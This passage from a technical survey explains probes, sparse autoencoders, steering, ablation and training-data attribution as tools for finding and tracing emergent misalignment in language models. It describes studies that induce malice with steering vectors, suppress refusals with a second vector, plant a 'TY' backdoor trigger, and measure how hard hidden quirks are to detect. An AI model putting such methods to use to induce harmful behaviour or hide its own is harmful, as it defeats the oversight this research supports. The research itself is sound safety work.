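The probe and the difference of means $v$ usually give different directions. If both sets of activations are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best probe direction is $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which gives extra weight to directions in which activations vary little. This weighting improves classification, but those directions may have little effect on the rest of the model.

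A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once, without labels. It approximates each activation as

$$h \approx b_0 + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of one component, also called a feature or a latent, and $f_i$ is its coefficient. Researchers then need a way to choose among tens of thousands or even millions of components.

One way is to compare a model before and after training, which is how Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, applied a similar search to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For component $k$, they calculate the shift

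$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar f_k^{\,\text{after}}(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[\bar f_k^{\,\text{before}}(x)\big],$$

where $\bar f_k(x)$ is the component's average coefficient over the tokens of $x$. A large shift shows that training changed the component, but the behaviour may not depend on it, so they also steer with each candidate.

The last method optimises a vector directly. Gradient descent looks for the vector that makes a chosen answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ most likely when added to the activations:

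$$v^\star = \arg\max_v\ \log p\big(y \mid x;\ h \leftarrow h + v\big).$$

Any of these directions can serve as a steering vector. Steering replaces the activation with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. The methods don't all steer equally well. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, cite an evaluation in which SAE features did worse than differences of means and optimised vectors.

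### Three claims and their tests

"The model has a direction for this behaviour" can mean three different things, each with its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read from the activations | Score a probe on examples it was not trained on | Higher accuracy than probes trained on shuffled labels |
| Adding the direction produces the behaviour | Steering | More of the behaviour than with a random vector of the same length, in coherent text |
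| The model's own behaviour runs through the direction | Ablation | Less of the behaviour than after removing a random direction |

Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With $\hat v$ as the direction scaled to length 1,

$$h' = h - (h^\top \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

A small example shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose an activation has two entries, $a$ and $b$, which are both 1 when the user's message contains an insult and both 0 otherwise. If the later layers use only $a$, a probe can detect the insult perfectly from $b$, but changing $b$ doesn't affect the output. Now suppose the model writes an angry answer whenever either entry is above one half. Adding 1 to $b$ then produces an angry answer to a polite message, but setting $b$ to 0 doesn't prevent angry answers to insults, because $a$ still triggers them.

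*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applied all three tests to one behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B. The model received 100 requests with a slightly inappropriate tone or emphasis, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. It asked a clarifying question in 42 cases.

A probe on the activation just before the answer predicted which of the two the model would do with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Part of this accuracy came from the requests themselves, because some are more ambiguous than others. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter model that had written none of the answers still reached 0.72.

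Jalal-Kamali computed a steering vector as a difference of means from half the requests and tested it on the other half. The share of clarifying questions rose from 0% at $\alpha = -12$ to 40% without steering and 86% at $\alpha = 12$. Ablating the direction at every layer cut clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23, respectively.

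This is good evidence for all three claims, but steering at −12 eliminated the clarifying questions, while ablation left some. The typical activation at that layer had a length of 12.1, so the strongest push was about as large as the activation itself. A push that large can suppress a behaviour that only partly depends on the direction. The same caution applies to the toxic persona, since Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment by subtracting its direction.

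### Readable but unused

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) describes a direction that passes the reading test but fails the steering test. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after one that has been settled, and the researchers tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, does too. They computed the direction as a difference of means from 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled. The direction separated the two kinds of prompt on new examples, including some written by another model.

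They then steered Gemma along this direction while it chose wagers between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change in wager was zero at every steering strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled", but it also rose by about 12 francs when they steered the other way. In a rougher check, they asked the model whether each gain or loss was settled, and steering raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14.0% to 19.8%. The direction therefore seems to have little effect even on how the model uses the concept, so the wager result does not show that the concept is irrelevant to the model's wagers.

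*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives three reasons an accurate probe may not reveal a cause. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept, later layers may never use the information, and a flexible enough probe can fit noise.

Even a direction that affects behaviour can mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to judge factual statements deceptively. They ranked SAE features by their alignment with the probe, $|w^\top d_i|$, and again by how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly on both measures changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features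 that ranked highly only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. On statements not used in the ranking, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% against 8.5%.

Probe accuracy is at best a rough guide to which directions are worth testing with an intervention. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives some support for trusting a sufficiently accurate probe without one. It tests directions for capitulation, where a model gives in and changes its answer. Ablating a direction with a probe score of 0.778 reduced these changes by 4.8 percentage points, while ablating directions with scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although even the 0.632 score was statistically significant. But in *Centered Ablation* (2026), the direction that best separated the two classes was the least effective to ablate.

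### Producing a behaviour without carrying it

Steering can change the language a model writes in, but ablation often does not. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding a language direction at layer 18 of a small Qwen model made 99.4% of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. When the model was already writing Chinese, removing the language component at an early or middle layer left the share of Chinese characters near its usual 89%, while removing it at layer 24 lowered the share to 17.6%. Later layers can restore what an earlier ablation removed, so a failed ablation at one layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction. Jalal-Kamali ablated at all 80 layers for this reason.

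Refusals are harder to explain in this way. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction both induces and suppresses refusals of harmful requests in two models. They then instructed the models to refuse everything and studied the resulting refusals of harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding directions brought little further improvement after about three, but ablating as many as five did not stop the refusals. In a small Qwen model, ablation changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent. Removing the direction for harmful requests had little effect on refusals of harmless ones. The same words, "I can't help with that", can come from different internal processes, so an explanation of one kind of refusal may not cover the other.

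A failed test also means little if the behaviour had no room to change. *The Pain Axis* (2026) produced expressions of distress by steering, but its ablations were less informative because the models showed no distress on neutral prompts, so there was none to remove. Steering has the opposite problem with traits that a model already shows strongly, such as the nine traits of task-oriented behaviour that Zeng and colleagues tested. Emergent misalignment avoids both problems because researchers can try to induce it in the original model, which shows almost none, and to remove it from the fine-tuned one.

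Successful steering may also work differently from the model's normal computation. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) selected two cases of strong steering: English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and changing verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model. The steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the natural change in activation between a prompt with scrambled examples and one with correct examples. Transplanting the natural activation at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of transplanting it at that layer and all the remaining ones.

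An edit can also act on a value that the model uses. In another experiment, Shih and colleagues trained models to track a changing state step by step, then altered the internal value of one intermediate state. The next step followed the altered value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the value than a changed answer would be, but the test requires knowing in advance what the next step should be, and nobody has a rule that predicts this for malice.

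A steering vector isn't unique either. For a small $\alpha$, steering changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens by about $\alpha J v$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument and test it on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Differences of means and principal components gave vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite), yet their effects were almost the same. But two vectors with hardly any effect would also look alike in that comparison. The refusal study is more convincing on this point, because three different constructions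 all gave reliable control over refusals of harmful requests in its Qwen model.

### OpenAI's latent attribution study

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires both versions, and the components that changed most may not be the ones that cause the misbehaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) estimates each component's causal role using only the misaligned model.

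They used a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair came from this model and responded to the same prompt, but one was misaligned and the other wasn't. Let $a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to $a_t$. The attribution of component $i$ is

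$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t^\top d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)^\top d_i\big).$$

This estimates how much the loss would rise, making the answer less likely, if the activation along $d_i$ were set to its average value. The first factor measures whether the component could affect the answer, and the second measures whether it is unusually active on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over the prompt, subtract the aligned answer's score from the misaligned answer's score, and average the differences over the pairs.

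Like an influence score, this is a first-order estimate of a counterfactual, but it varies an activation instead of the weight of a training example. It makes the search practical, because the autoencoders typically have two million components and ablating each one would take a separate run of the model.

The researchers then steered with the 100 highest-scoring components. Many of them reduced misalignment when subtracted from the misaligned model, or caused it when added to a separate, well-behaved model. More of these components worked than of the 100 whose activation differed most between the two models, and their average effect was larger. The researchers found the same using 148 pairs of answers for a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

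One component ranked first in both cases. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary text, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Adding it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increase in each case among the components they tested.

The attribution score estimates the effect of ablating a feature, but the experiment that checked it used steering. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the provocative feature can produce both behaviours than that both normally depend on it. Wang and colleagues had also studied models trained on bad health advice, and they singled out the toxic persona feature. The feature that researchers identify as responsible may depend on how they select features.

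### A vector from one example

A steering vector optimised on a single example can also produce broad misalignment. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky optimised each of four vectors on one programming prompt to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model more likely to write one harmful piece of code. Dunefsky then added each vector while the model answered the eight general questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. The vectors often led to refusals, so Dunefsky used a second vector to suppress them.

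The steered model's answers were much more likely to be harmful than the unsteered model's, though many were still harmless. Suppressing refusals alone had a much smaller effect. At moderate steering strength the harmful answers showed general malice, but at high strength they were about code and hacking, which is closer to the example used to make the vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found the most severe misalignment at moderate strength, and almost none when the vector was added at later layers.

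The four vectors had cosine similarities between 0.217 and 0.374. Random vectors in 5,120 dimensions would have similarities near zero, so these four are related, but they do not identify a single direction for misalignment. In a training experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised increases in their chosen SAE components during fine-tuning. Misalignment returned with prolonged training, and their evidence suggests that it did so through other features or layers.

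In a comment on Dunefsky's post, one of the researchers behind the original study wrote that fine-tuning had needed a diverse dataset to produce the effect. The comment suggests that a model can memorise a few training examples, whereas a single added vector cannot and has to capture something more general. If so, the amount of data needed to find a direction is a poor guide to the amount needed to fine-tune a model to show the behaviour.

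### Where the direction came from

Dunefsky's example helped locate a direction, but the model learned nothing from it because the weights never changed. The same is true of the texts used to train a probe or compute a difference of means. Researchers often write or generate these texts after the model has been trained, in which case the texts cannot be the source of what it learned.

A direction describes how a model represents a behaviour now, and different training histories could have produced the same direction. Steering the original model can show that a direction existed before fine-tuning, as it did for the toxic persona, but it doesn't identify the documents that formed the direction. Tracing persona features to web text, as Vetter and colleagues did, requires a separate method. Even a rank-one adapter, which can act much like a steering vector, doesn't record which examples shaped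 it.

How a model was trained also affects how easily researchers can find a behaviour inside it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to discover the quirks with four interpretability methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

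The results varied widely between models that behaved alike. With activation oracles, an investigator that didn't know the quirk identified it in 41.1% of attempts on average. The researchers also distilled these quirky models by training other models on their answers. The distilled models showed the quirks about as often as the originals, but the investigator identified them in only 16.3% of attempts. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into an ordinary stage of preference training instead of adding it afterwards. The source of the training data also affected the results, but its order made little difference for the one quirk they checked.

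A low score here means that the method failed to reveal the quirk, usually from prompts unrelated to it, but a direction may still carry it. The score also doesn't let us infer the training method, because the ranking of training methods varied across quirks and between the two base models. The models had only about a billion parameters, and none of the quirks was dangerous. Still, quirks were often easier to find after narrow training on a finished model than after integrated training, and access to the original model generally helped. Most experiments on emergent misalignment have both advantages, so a similar tendency acquired gradually during ordinary training could be much harder to find than the toxic persona was.

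## Attributing an internal direction to training data

An influence function can estimate which training examples would strengthen an internal direction, though the direction itself doesn't record which examples produced it. Influence scores can be derived for any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, including how far an activation lies along a direction. Kowal and colleagues named the resulting score Concept Influence. They then simplified it step by step, and the simplest version measures how far each training text's activations lie along the direction. This version takes very little compute because it needs no gradients, but each simplification discards something about how training works.

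### Deriving Concept Influence

Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the activation at a chosen layer when the model processes a test text $x$, and let $v$ be a fixed direction. The target is no longer the log-probability of a test answer but

$$f(\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta).$$

Putting this into the influence formula gives the score of a training example $z_m$:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta\big[v^\top a(x)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m).$$

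A positive score means that extra weight on $z_m$ would move the activation on $x$ further along $v$. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign from their equation for Concept Influence, so computing the score from the equation as written, using the loss gradient, would rank the examples in reverse order. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, keep the sign in a similar method that targets a measure of what an attention head does. They also checked their scores by retraining small models. Removing at most a tenth of the training data, chosen by score, delayed the formation of the heads they studied, while removing the same amount at random had almost no effect. Influence on an internal quantity can therefore predict the effects of training, at least for attention heads in models of up to 160 million parameters.

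The test text still affects the score, but only through the gradient of its activation along $v$. Kowal and colleagues used answers that the fine-tuned model had written. They picked the ones that a judge rated highest for the trait, such as "evil", and averaged the gradients over them.

The next step is to apply the chain rule to both gradients. Let $J_x = \partial a(x)/\partial\theta$ be the Jacobian on the test text, a matrix with one row for each entry of the activation and one column for each weight. Let $J_m$ be the same matrix for the training example, and let $g_m = \nabla_a \mathcal{L}(z_m)$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. Then

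$$\nabla_\theta\big[v^\top a(x)\big] = J_x^\top v, \qquad \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m) = J_m^\top g_m,$$

and the score becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_m) = -\,v^\top J_x\, H^{-1} J_m^\top\, g_m.$$

The vector $-g_m$ is the change in activation that would most quickly make the training answer more likely. $J_m^\top$ converts this into a change in the weights, and $H^{-1}$ rescales that change. $J_x$ converts the rescaled change into a change in activation on the test text, and $v$ measures how much of that lies along the direction.

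The second chain-rule equation is complete only for weights before the chosen layer's activation. Later weights also affect the loss, but they can't affect $a(x)$, so their part of the target gradient is zero. Because EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, these weights contribute nothing to the score. Kowal and colleagues took their directions from layer 20 of a Qwen model and layer 16 of a Llama model. If a training example made later layers respond more strongly to the direction, the model's behaviour would change, but the example's score would not include that effect.

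### Setting the Hessian to the identity

The first approximation replaces $H$ with the identity matrix $I$:

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_m) \approx -\,v^\top M g_m, \qquad M = J_x J_m^\top.$$

Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity discards the curvature of the loss. Kowal and colleagues added a damping term of 0.001 to the Hessian, so its inverse multiplies a movement by 1,000 where the loss is completely flat, but only by about 1 where the curvature is 1. The identity multiplies both movements by 1.

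The simplified score has an exact meaning of its own, though. One step of gradient descent on $z_m$ changes the weights by $-\eta J_m^\top g_m$, so to first order it changes the projection on the test text by

$$\Delta\big(v^\top a(x)\big) \approx -\,\eta\, v^\top M g_m.$$

This is the simplified score times the step size. The full influence formula estimates how the best-fitting weights would shift if the example counted more, while the simplified one estimates what the next training step would do. Researchers who study how fine-tuning changes a model's predictions use the same expression. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the change in a model's token probabilities using a matrix of the same form, called the empirical neural tangent kernel. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes this kernel as the way an update on one example affects the outputs on another.

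It is unclear how much accuracy is lost by replacing the curvature with the identity. Kreer and colleagues rank plain gradient similarity as the least faithful of the main approximations. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) compared five versions of the curvature on small classifiers of handwritten digits, using about 5,000 retrainings per setting. More accurate curvature produced scores that better predicted the results of retraining, but the differences narrowed as training approached convergence. They did not test the identity. If the pattern carries over to language models, curvature should matter more after a short fine-tuning run, such as the single pass through the data used by Kowal and colleagues, than after a long one.

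This approximation also saves only a limited amount of compute, because it still needs a gradient over all the weights for every training example. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that storing such gradients for 10,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 140 terabytes.

### Setting the kernel to the identity

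The second approximation removes the weights from the calculation. It sets $M = I$, which leaves

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z_m) \approx -\,v^\top g_m.$$

$M_{ij}$ measures how much a weight change that raises entry $j$ of the activation on the training text also raises entry $i$ of the activation on the test text. Setting $M$ to the identity assumes that the push on the training text carries over to the test text with its size and direction unchanged.

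A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Take $v = (1, 0)$ and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a training example pushes the activation along $(0, 1)$, at right angles to $v$. With $M = I$, the example's score is 0. With the real kernel, the push becomes $(0.8, 1)$ on the test text, and the score is 0.8. Training on this example would strengthen the behaviour, although the training text has no component along $v$.

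There is one case where $M$ really is proportional to the identity. If a single linear layer computes the activation as $a = Wh$, and only $W$ is trained, then

$$M = \big(h(x)^\top h(z_m)\big)\, I,$$

where $h(x)$ and $h(z_m)$ are the layer's inputs on the two texts. Nothing gets mixed, but the push carries over only as far as the inputs are similar. Ran and colleagues derive the matching result for a language model's output layer, where the dot product of two examples' gradients at one token position is exactly the similarity of their prediction errors times the similarity of their final activations. Setting $M = I$ drops that second factor, which can be enough to change a ranking. An example with a push of 0.7 along $v$ and an input similarity of 0.1 has a true score of 0.07, while one with a push of only 0.3 and a similarity of 0.5 has a score of 0.15.

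In a transformer, every layer adds its output to a running total, so the last linear map in each layer contributes a term of this simple form. The mixing comes from changes that pass through further layers before reaching the chosen one. A low-rank adapter on a linear map also adds some mixing, but only in the few dimensions it can write to, and none at the start of fine-tuning, when its output matrix is zero. The identity therefore approximates the direction of the carried-over push somewhat better early in fine-tuning than later, but it never approximates the size well.

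Setting $M$ to the identity removes the test text from the formula. This is a serious problem for explaining emergent misalignment, in which training on medical questions changes the answers to questions about money or power. $M$ describes how strongly a push on a medical text carries over to a question about money. Replacing it with the identity assumes that every training example generalises completely, and therefore equally.

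The remaining quantity, $-v^\top g_m$, still depends on the training loss. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of $v$ to the activation while the model processes the training answer changes the loss by about $\alpha\, v^\top g_m$. The score is therefore the fall in loss per unit of steering, and one can estimate it by running the model on the example with and without steering. Wang and colleagues did nearly this for whole datasets with the toxic-persona direction, and their results suggest that the score can separate bad datasets from good ones, at least for a direction that steers the model well.

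### Projection difference

The third approximation removes the last gradient. For a training prompt $x_m$ with answer $y_m$, let $y'_m$ be the answer that the model itself gives to the same prompt. Kowal and colleagues replace the push with the gap between the activations on the two answers:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pd}}(z_m) = v^\top\big[a(x_m, y_m) - a(x_m, y'_m)\big].$$

This is projection difference, a score from Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors. The push is $-g_m$, so the gap should replace the negative gradient, but Kowal and colleagues equate it with the positive gradient. This second missing minus sign cancels the first, so the final formula has the correct sign, and a high score marks an example that should strengthen the behaviour.

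Their reasoning is that a large gradient goes with a large difference between what the model would have written and what the training data contains. At the output layer, something close to this is exactly true. Let $u_w$ be the output embedding of token $w$, the vector that the model compares with its final activation $h_t$ to score that token. Ran and colleagues show that at each position $t$ of the training answer,

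$$-\nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L} = u_{y_t} - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_t}\big[u_w\big].$$

The push is the training token's embedding minus the average embedding of the tokens the model expected. It is zero if the model was already certain of the training token, just as projection difference is zero if the model would have written the training answer anyway.

The two calculations differ in other respects. The exact formula compares fixed token embeddings, while projection difference compares activations. The formula also averages over everything the model might have written next, given the training text so far. Projection difference uses one complete answer, which may differ from the training answer in subject or length as well as in malice. At a middle layer, the true push has passed backwards through all the later layers, which can change its direction.

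The gap also compares activations as the model reads two finished answers, whereas the gradient describes what would make the model more likely to write one of them. A direction can distinguish between texts the model reads without much affecting what it writes. For example, Walsh and Barkett's direction for settled gains and losses separated two kinds of prompt but barely changed Gemma's wagers. If a direction has no effect on the later layers, $v^\top g_m$ is zero for every training example, but projection difference can still be large and rank the examples by something that the training loss doesn't depend on.

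Projection difference is derived from an influence formula that uses the weights at the end of training, when the gap between the model's own answers and the training answers has shrunk. Kowal and colleagues instead compute it on the original model, before fine-tuning, where it approximates the effect of the first training step on each example. This is more useful to a developer who wants to screen a dataset before training on it, but it can't account for anything the model learns later in the run.

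### The vector filter

The last approximation drops the model's own answer:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{vf}}(z_m) = v^\top a(x_m, y_m).$$

Kowal and colleagues call this the vector filter. It is the ranking one gets by applying a linear probe to each training text, since a probe's offset doesn't affect the order. Take $v = (1, 0)$ again and two training examples:

| | Activation on the training answer | Activation on the model's own answer | Projection difference | Vector filter |
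|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Example B | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.95, 0.2) | 0.05 | 1.0 |

Projection difference ranks A far above B, while the vector filter ranks B first because B shows slightly more of the trait. But the model would have given nearly the same answer without any training, so training on B would change it little. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the vector filter.

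If we use the kernel from the earlier example and substitute the gaps for the pushes, A's score would be $0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.62$ and B's would be $0.05 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = -0.03$. A would still rank first, but B would now slightly weaken the behaviour, so even projection difference would give B the wrong sign.

Leaving out the model's own answer does no harm if its projection is about the same for every prompt, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a ranking. This is plausible for malice in a well-behaved model, whose answers all lie near the low end of the direction. It is less plausible when the prompts vary along the direction. For example, a calm, correct answer to a question about poisons may lie further along an "evil" direction than a bad answer about car maintenance. The assumption also fails for traits that the model already shows on some prompts, which Kowal and colleagues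 suggest is why projection difference was the best method for sycophancy on two of their datasets.

Projection difference and the vector filter are faster than Concept Influence. Kowal and colleagues took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples with Concept Influence, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds, most of it spent generating the model's own answers, and the vector filter took 57 seconds.

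### Representation Gradient Tracing

It is also possible to avoid gradients over the weights but keep those over the activations. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, do this in a method called Representation Gradient Tracing, or RepT. It uses no concept direction. It starts from a particular bad answer and looks for similar training examples, where each example $z$ has the signature

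$$s(z) = \big[\,a_{\text{last}}(z)\,;\ g_{\text{first}}(z)\,\big].$$

The first half of the signature is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarises the prompt. The second half is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer. The score of a training example is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the bad answer. Li and colleagues use the layer whose activations differ most from those of the layer before it, or the final layer if no single layer stands out.

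The derivation above helps explain why this might work. If the target is the log-probability of a test answer whose activation gradient is $g_x$, then setting $H = I$ turns the influence score into $g_x^\top M g_m$. Setting $M = I$ as well leaves $g_x^\top g_m$, the kind of comparison the second half of the signature makes. The first half restores a measure of how similar the two contexts are, which is exactly what $M$ contributed in the linear case.

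But RepT adds the two similarities, whereas the linear case multiplies them. If the contexts are unrelated, with a similarity of 0, and the pushes are identical, the product is 0 because a weight change made in one context doesn't affect the other, but the sum is still positive. If the contexts are identical and the pushes are opposite, the product is negative, but the two parts of the sum cancel. The formula also doesn't balance the two halves, so the longer vector counts for more. In Ran and colleagues' method, one of the two scores does multiply the similarity of the final activations by the similarity of the gradients with respect to them. In a small demonstration with the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", this score ranked a paraphrase with different nouns and a different verb ("Feline dozing on coverlet") above two texts that shared words with the query but not its meaning.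 The other score, which compares errors token by token, had ranked the paraphrase below them.

Li and colleagues tested RepT by planting bad examples in an ordinary instruction dataset, fine-tuning on the mixture, and counting how many of the 100 top-ranked examples were planted. The planted examples were answers to harmful requests, prompts containing the trigger "TY" paired with answers whose sentiment had been altered, or false statements that replaced silver with sodium. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. LESS compares gradients with respect to the weights, after adjusting those gradients for the optimiser.

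| Planted examples | Share of the dataset | RepT | LESS | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 0.996 | 0.425 | 0.056 |
| Trigger "TY" | 5% | 0.999 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| Sodium for silver | 10% | 0.939 | 0.177 | 0.347 |

On the trigger task, the influence function did no better than picking examples at random. RepT was close to perfect on all three tasks. It was also much faster, taking 0.37 hours for the harmful answers compared with 20.11 for the influence function. The same gradients can also be compared token by token. When the model wrongly named sodium as the element with atomic number 47, the symbol "Na" scored highest within the training texts.

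These tasks favour a method that compares prompts, however, because the test prompts resemble the planted ones. Every triggered prompt contains "TY", and the harmful requests stand out from the ordinary instructions around them, so a method could find the planted examples just by recognising their prompts. Li and colleagues report that the two halves of the signature together did better than either alone, so the gradient does contribute something. But a method that finds planted examples may not predict what happens when they are removed. In emergent misalignment, the bad advice is about medicine and the test questions are not, so the first half of the signature would help much less. The second half covers only the first token of the answer, which may well be the same in good and bad medical advice.

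### When the probe ranking is a fair shortcut

Kowal and colleagues describe projection difference and the vector filter as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The error of a first-order approximation normally shrinks as some quantity gets small. In the influence formula that quantity is the extra weight $\epsilon$, but setting $M$ to the identity or replacing a gradient with a gap involves no such quantity. The derivation therefore shows how the scores are related but does not bound the difference between them.

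For a ranking, the approximations don't need to be accurate as long as their errors are similar for every example. The vector filter is a fair shortcut if four things hold:

- The curvature would not reorder the examples.
- Pushes from all the training examples carry over to the test prompts about equally well and without much mixing, which is most likely when the examples share a format and a subject that is close to that of the test prompts.
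- Steering with the direction changes what the model writes, and the texts that lie far along it are also the ones that steering makes more likely.
- The model's own answers lie at about the same point along the direction for all the prompts. Projection difference doesn't need this condition.

Screening opinion answers for ones that would make a model express extreme opinions nearly meets these conditions. One can check the second condition on a few hundred examples by computing the full gradient product, $-v^\top M g_m$, and comparing the two rankings.

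The shortcut has the least support when the training text shows no sign of the trait. One dataset used by Kowal and colleagues contains school arithmetic with mistakes. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer doubles 48 to get May's figure. This text contains nothing malicious for a probe to detect. If training on it makes a model more malicious, the effect has to come through the kernel, like the push along $(0, 1)$, or through something else that the shortcut leaves out. Kowal and colleagues found that the vector filter sometimes failed completely on this dataset, but was competitive with influence functions where the training data was closer to the test questions.

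A wider comparison also suggests that the discarded terms matter. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve attribution methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. One method takes the dot product of the final-layer activations of a training text and a test text, which amounts to a vector filter with the test text's activation as $v$. Rankings based on gradients agreed only weakly with rankings based on activations. Agreement varied by task but was stable across models, so checking the shortcut on a small model may be informative about a larger model on the same task, but is a poor guide to other tasks.

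Weak agreement between the rankings doesn't show which one is wrong. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) varied the content of questions and the format of their answers separately, and found that the format determines how similar two gradients are. Concept Influence replaces the test answer's loss gradient with the gradient of a direction, but it still uses the training example's loss gradient, so it may still favour examples for their format. A probe ranking that disagrees with it could be the better one, and testing this requires changing the data and retraining the model.

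## When a change in training amounts to a change in activations

Training changes a model's weights and steering changes its activations, but in one case the two produce exactly the same model. A linear layer turns an incoming vector $x$ into $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector, the bias. Adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $m$ to the output gives

$$(Wx + b) + mv = Wx + (b + mv).$$

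The steered model is therefore identical to an unsteered model with the bias $b + mv$. On this basis, *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a special case of a weight update. The identity holds at any strength $m$, but only if the vector $v$ is added at every token, because a bias acts on all of them. If the layer has no bias, steering is equivalent to giving it the bias $mv$.

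Researchers can also train only a model's biases, which produces nothing except steering vectors. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025). They trained one vector per layer in four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and froze everything else. Accuracy ranged from 6.9 percentage points below full fine-tuning to 7.9 above it. On grade-school word problems, one small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 0.63% to 73.84%, compared with 78.91% after full fine-tuning.

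Sinii and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning skills that the model already has. But they assume that a steering vector can't create new abilities, which their experiment doesn't test. Part of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, since an answer earned a reward only if the model put it in a marked box.

### Inputs that a fixed vector cannot match

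Most training also changes $W$. A change $\Delta W$ shifts the layer's output by $\Delta W x$, which depends on the input. Take

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the three inputs $(5, 1)$, $(5, 3)$ and $(5, -1)$. The shifts are $(1, 0)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The fixed vector $(1, 0)$ matches the shift on the first input, but is too weak for the second and points the wrong way for the third.

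It is still the best fixed vector for these inputs if we measure the error by squared distance. In general, the best choice is the average shift, $\Delta W \bar{x}$, and the average squared error that remains is

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top\big),$$

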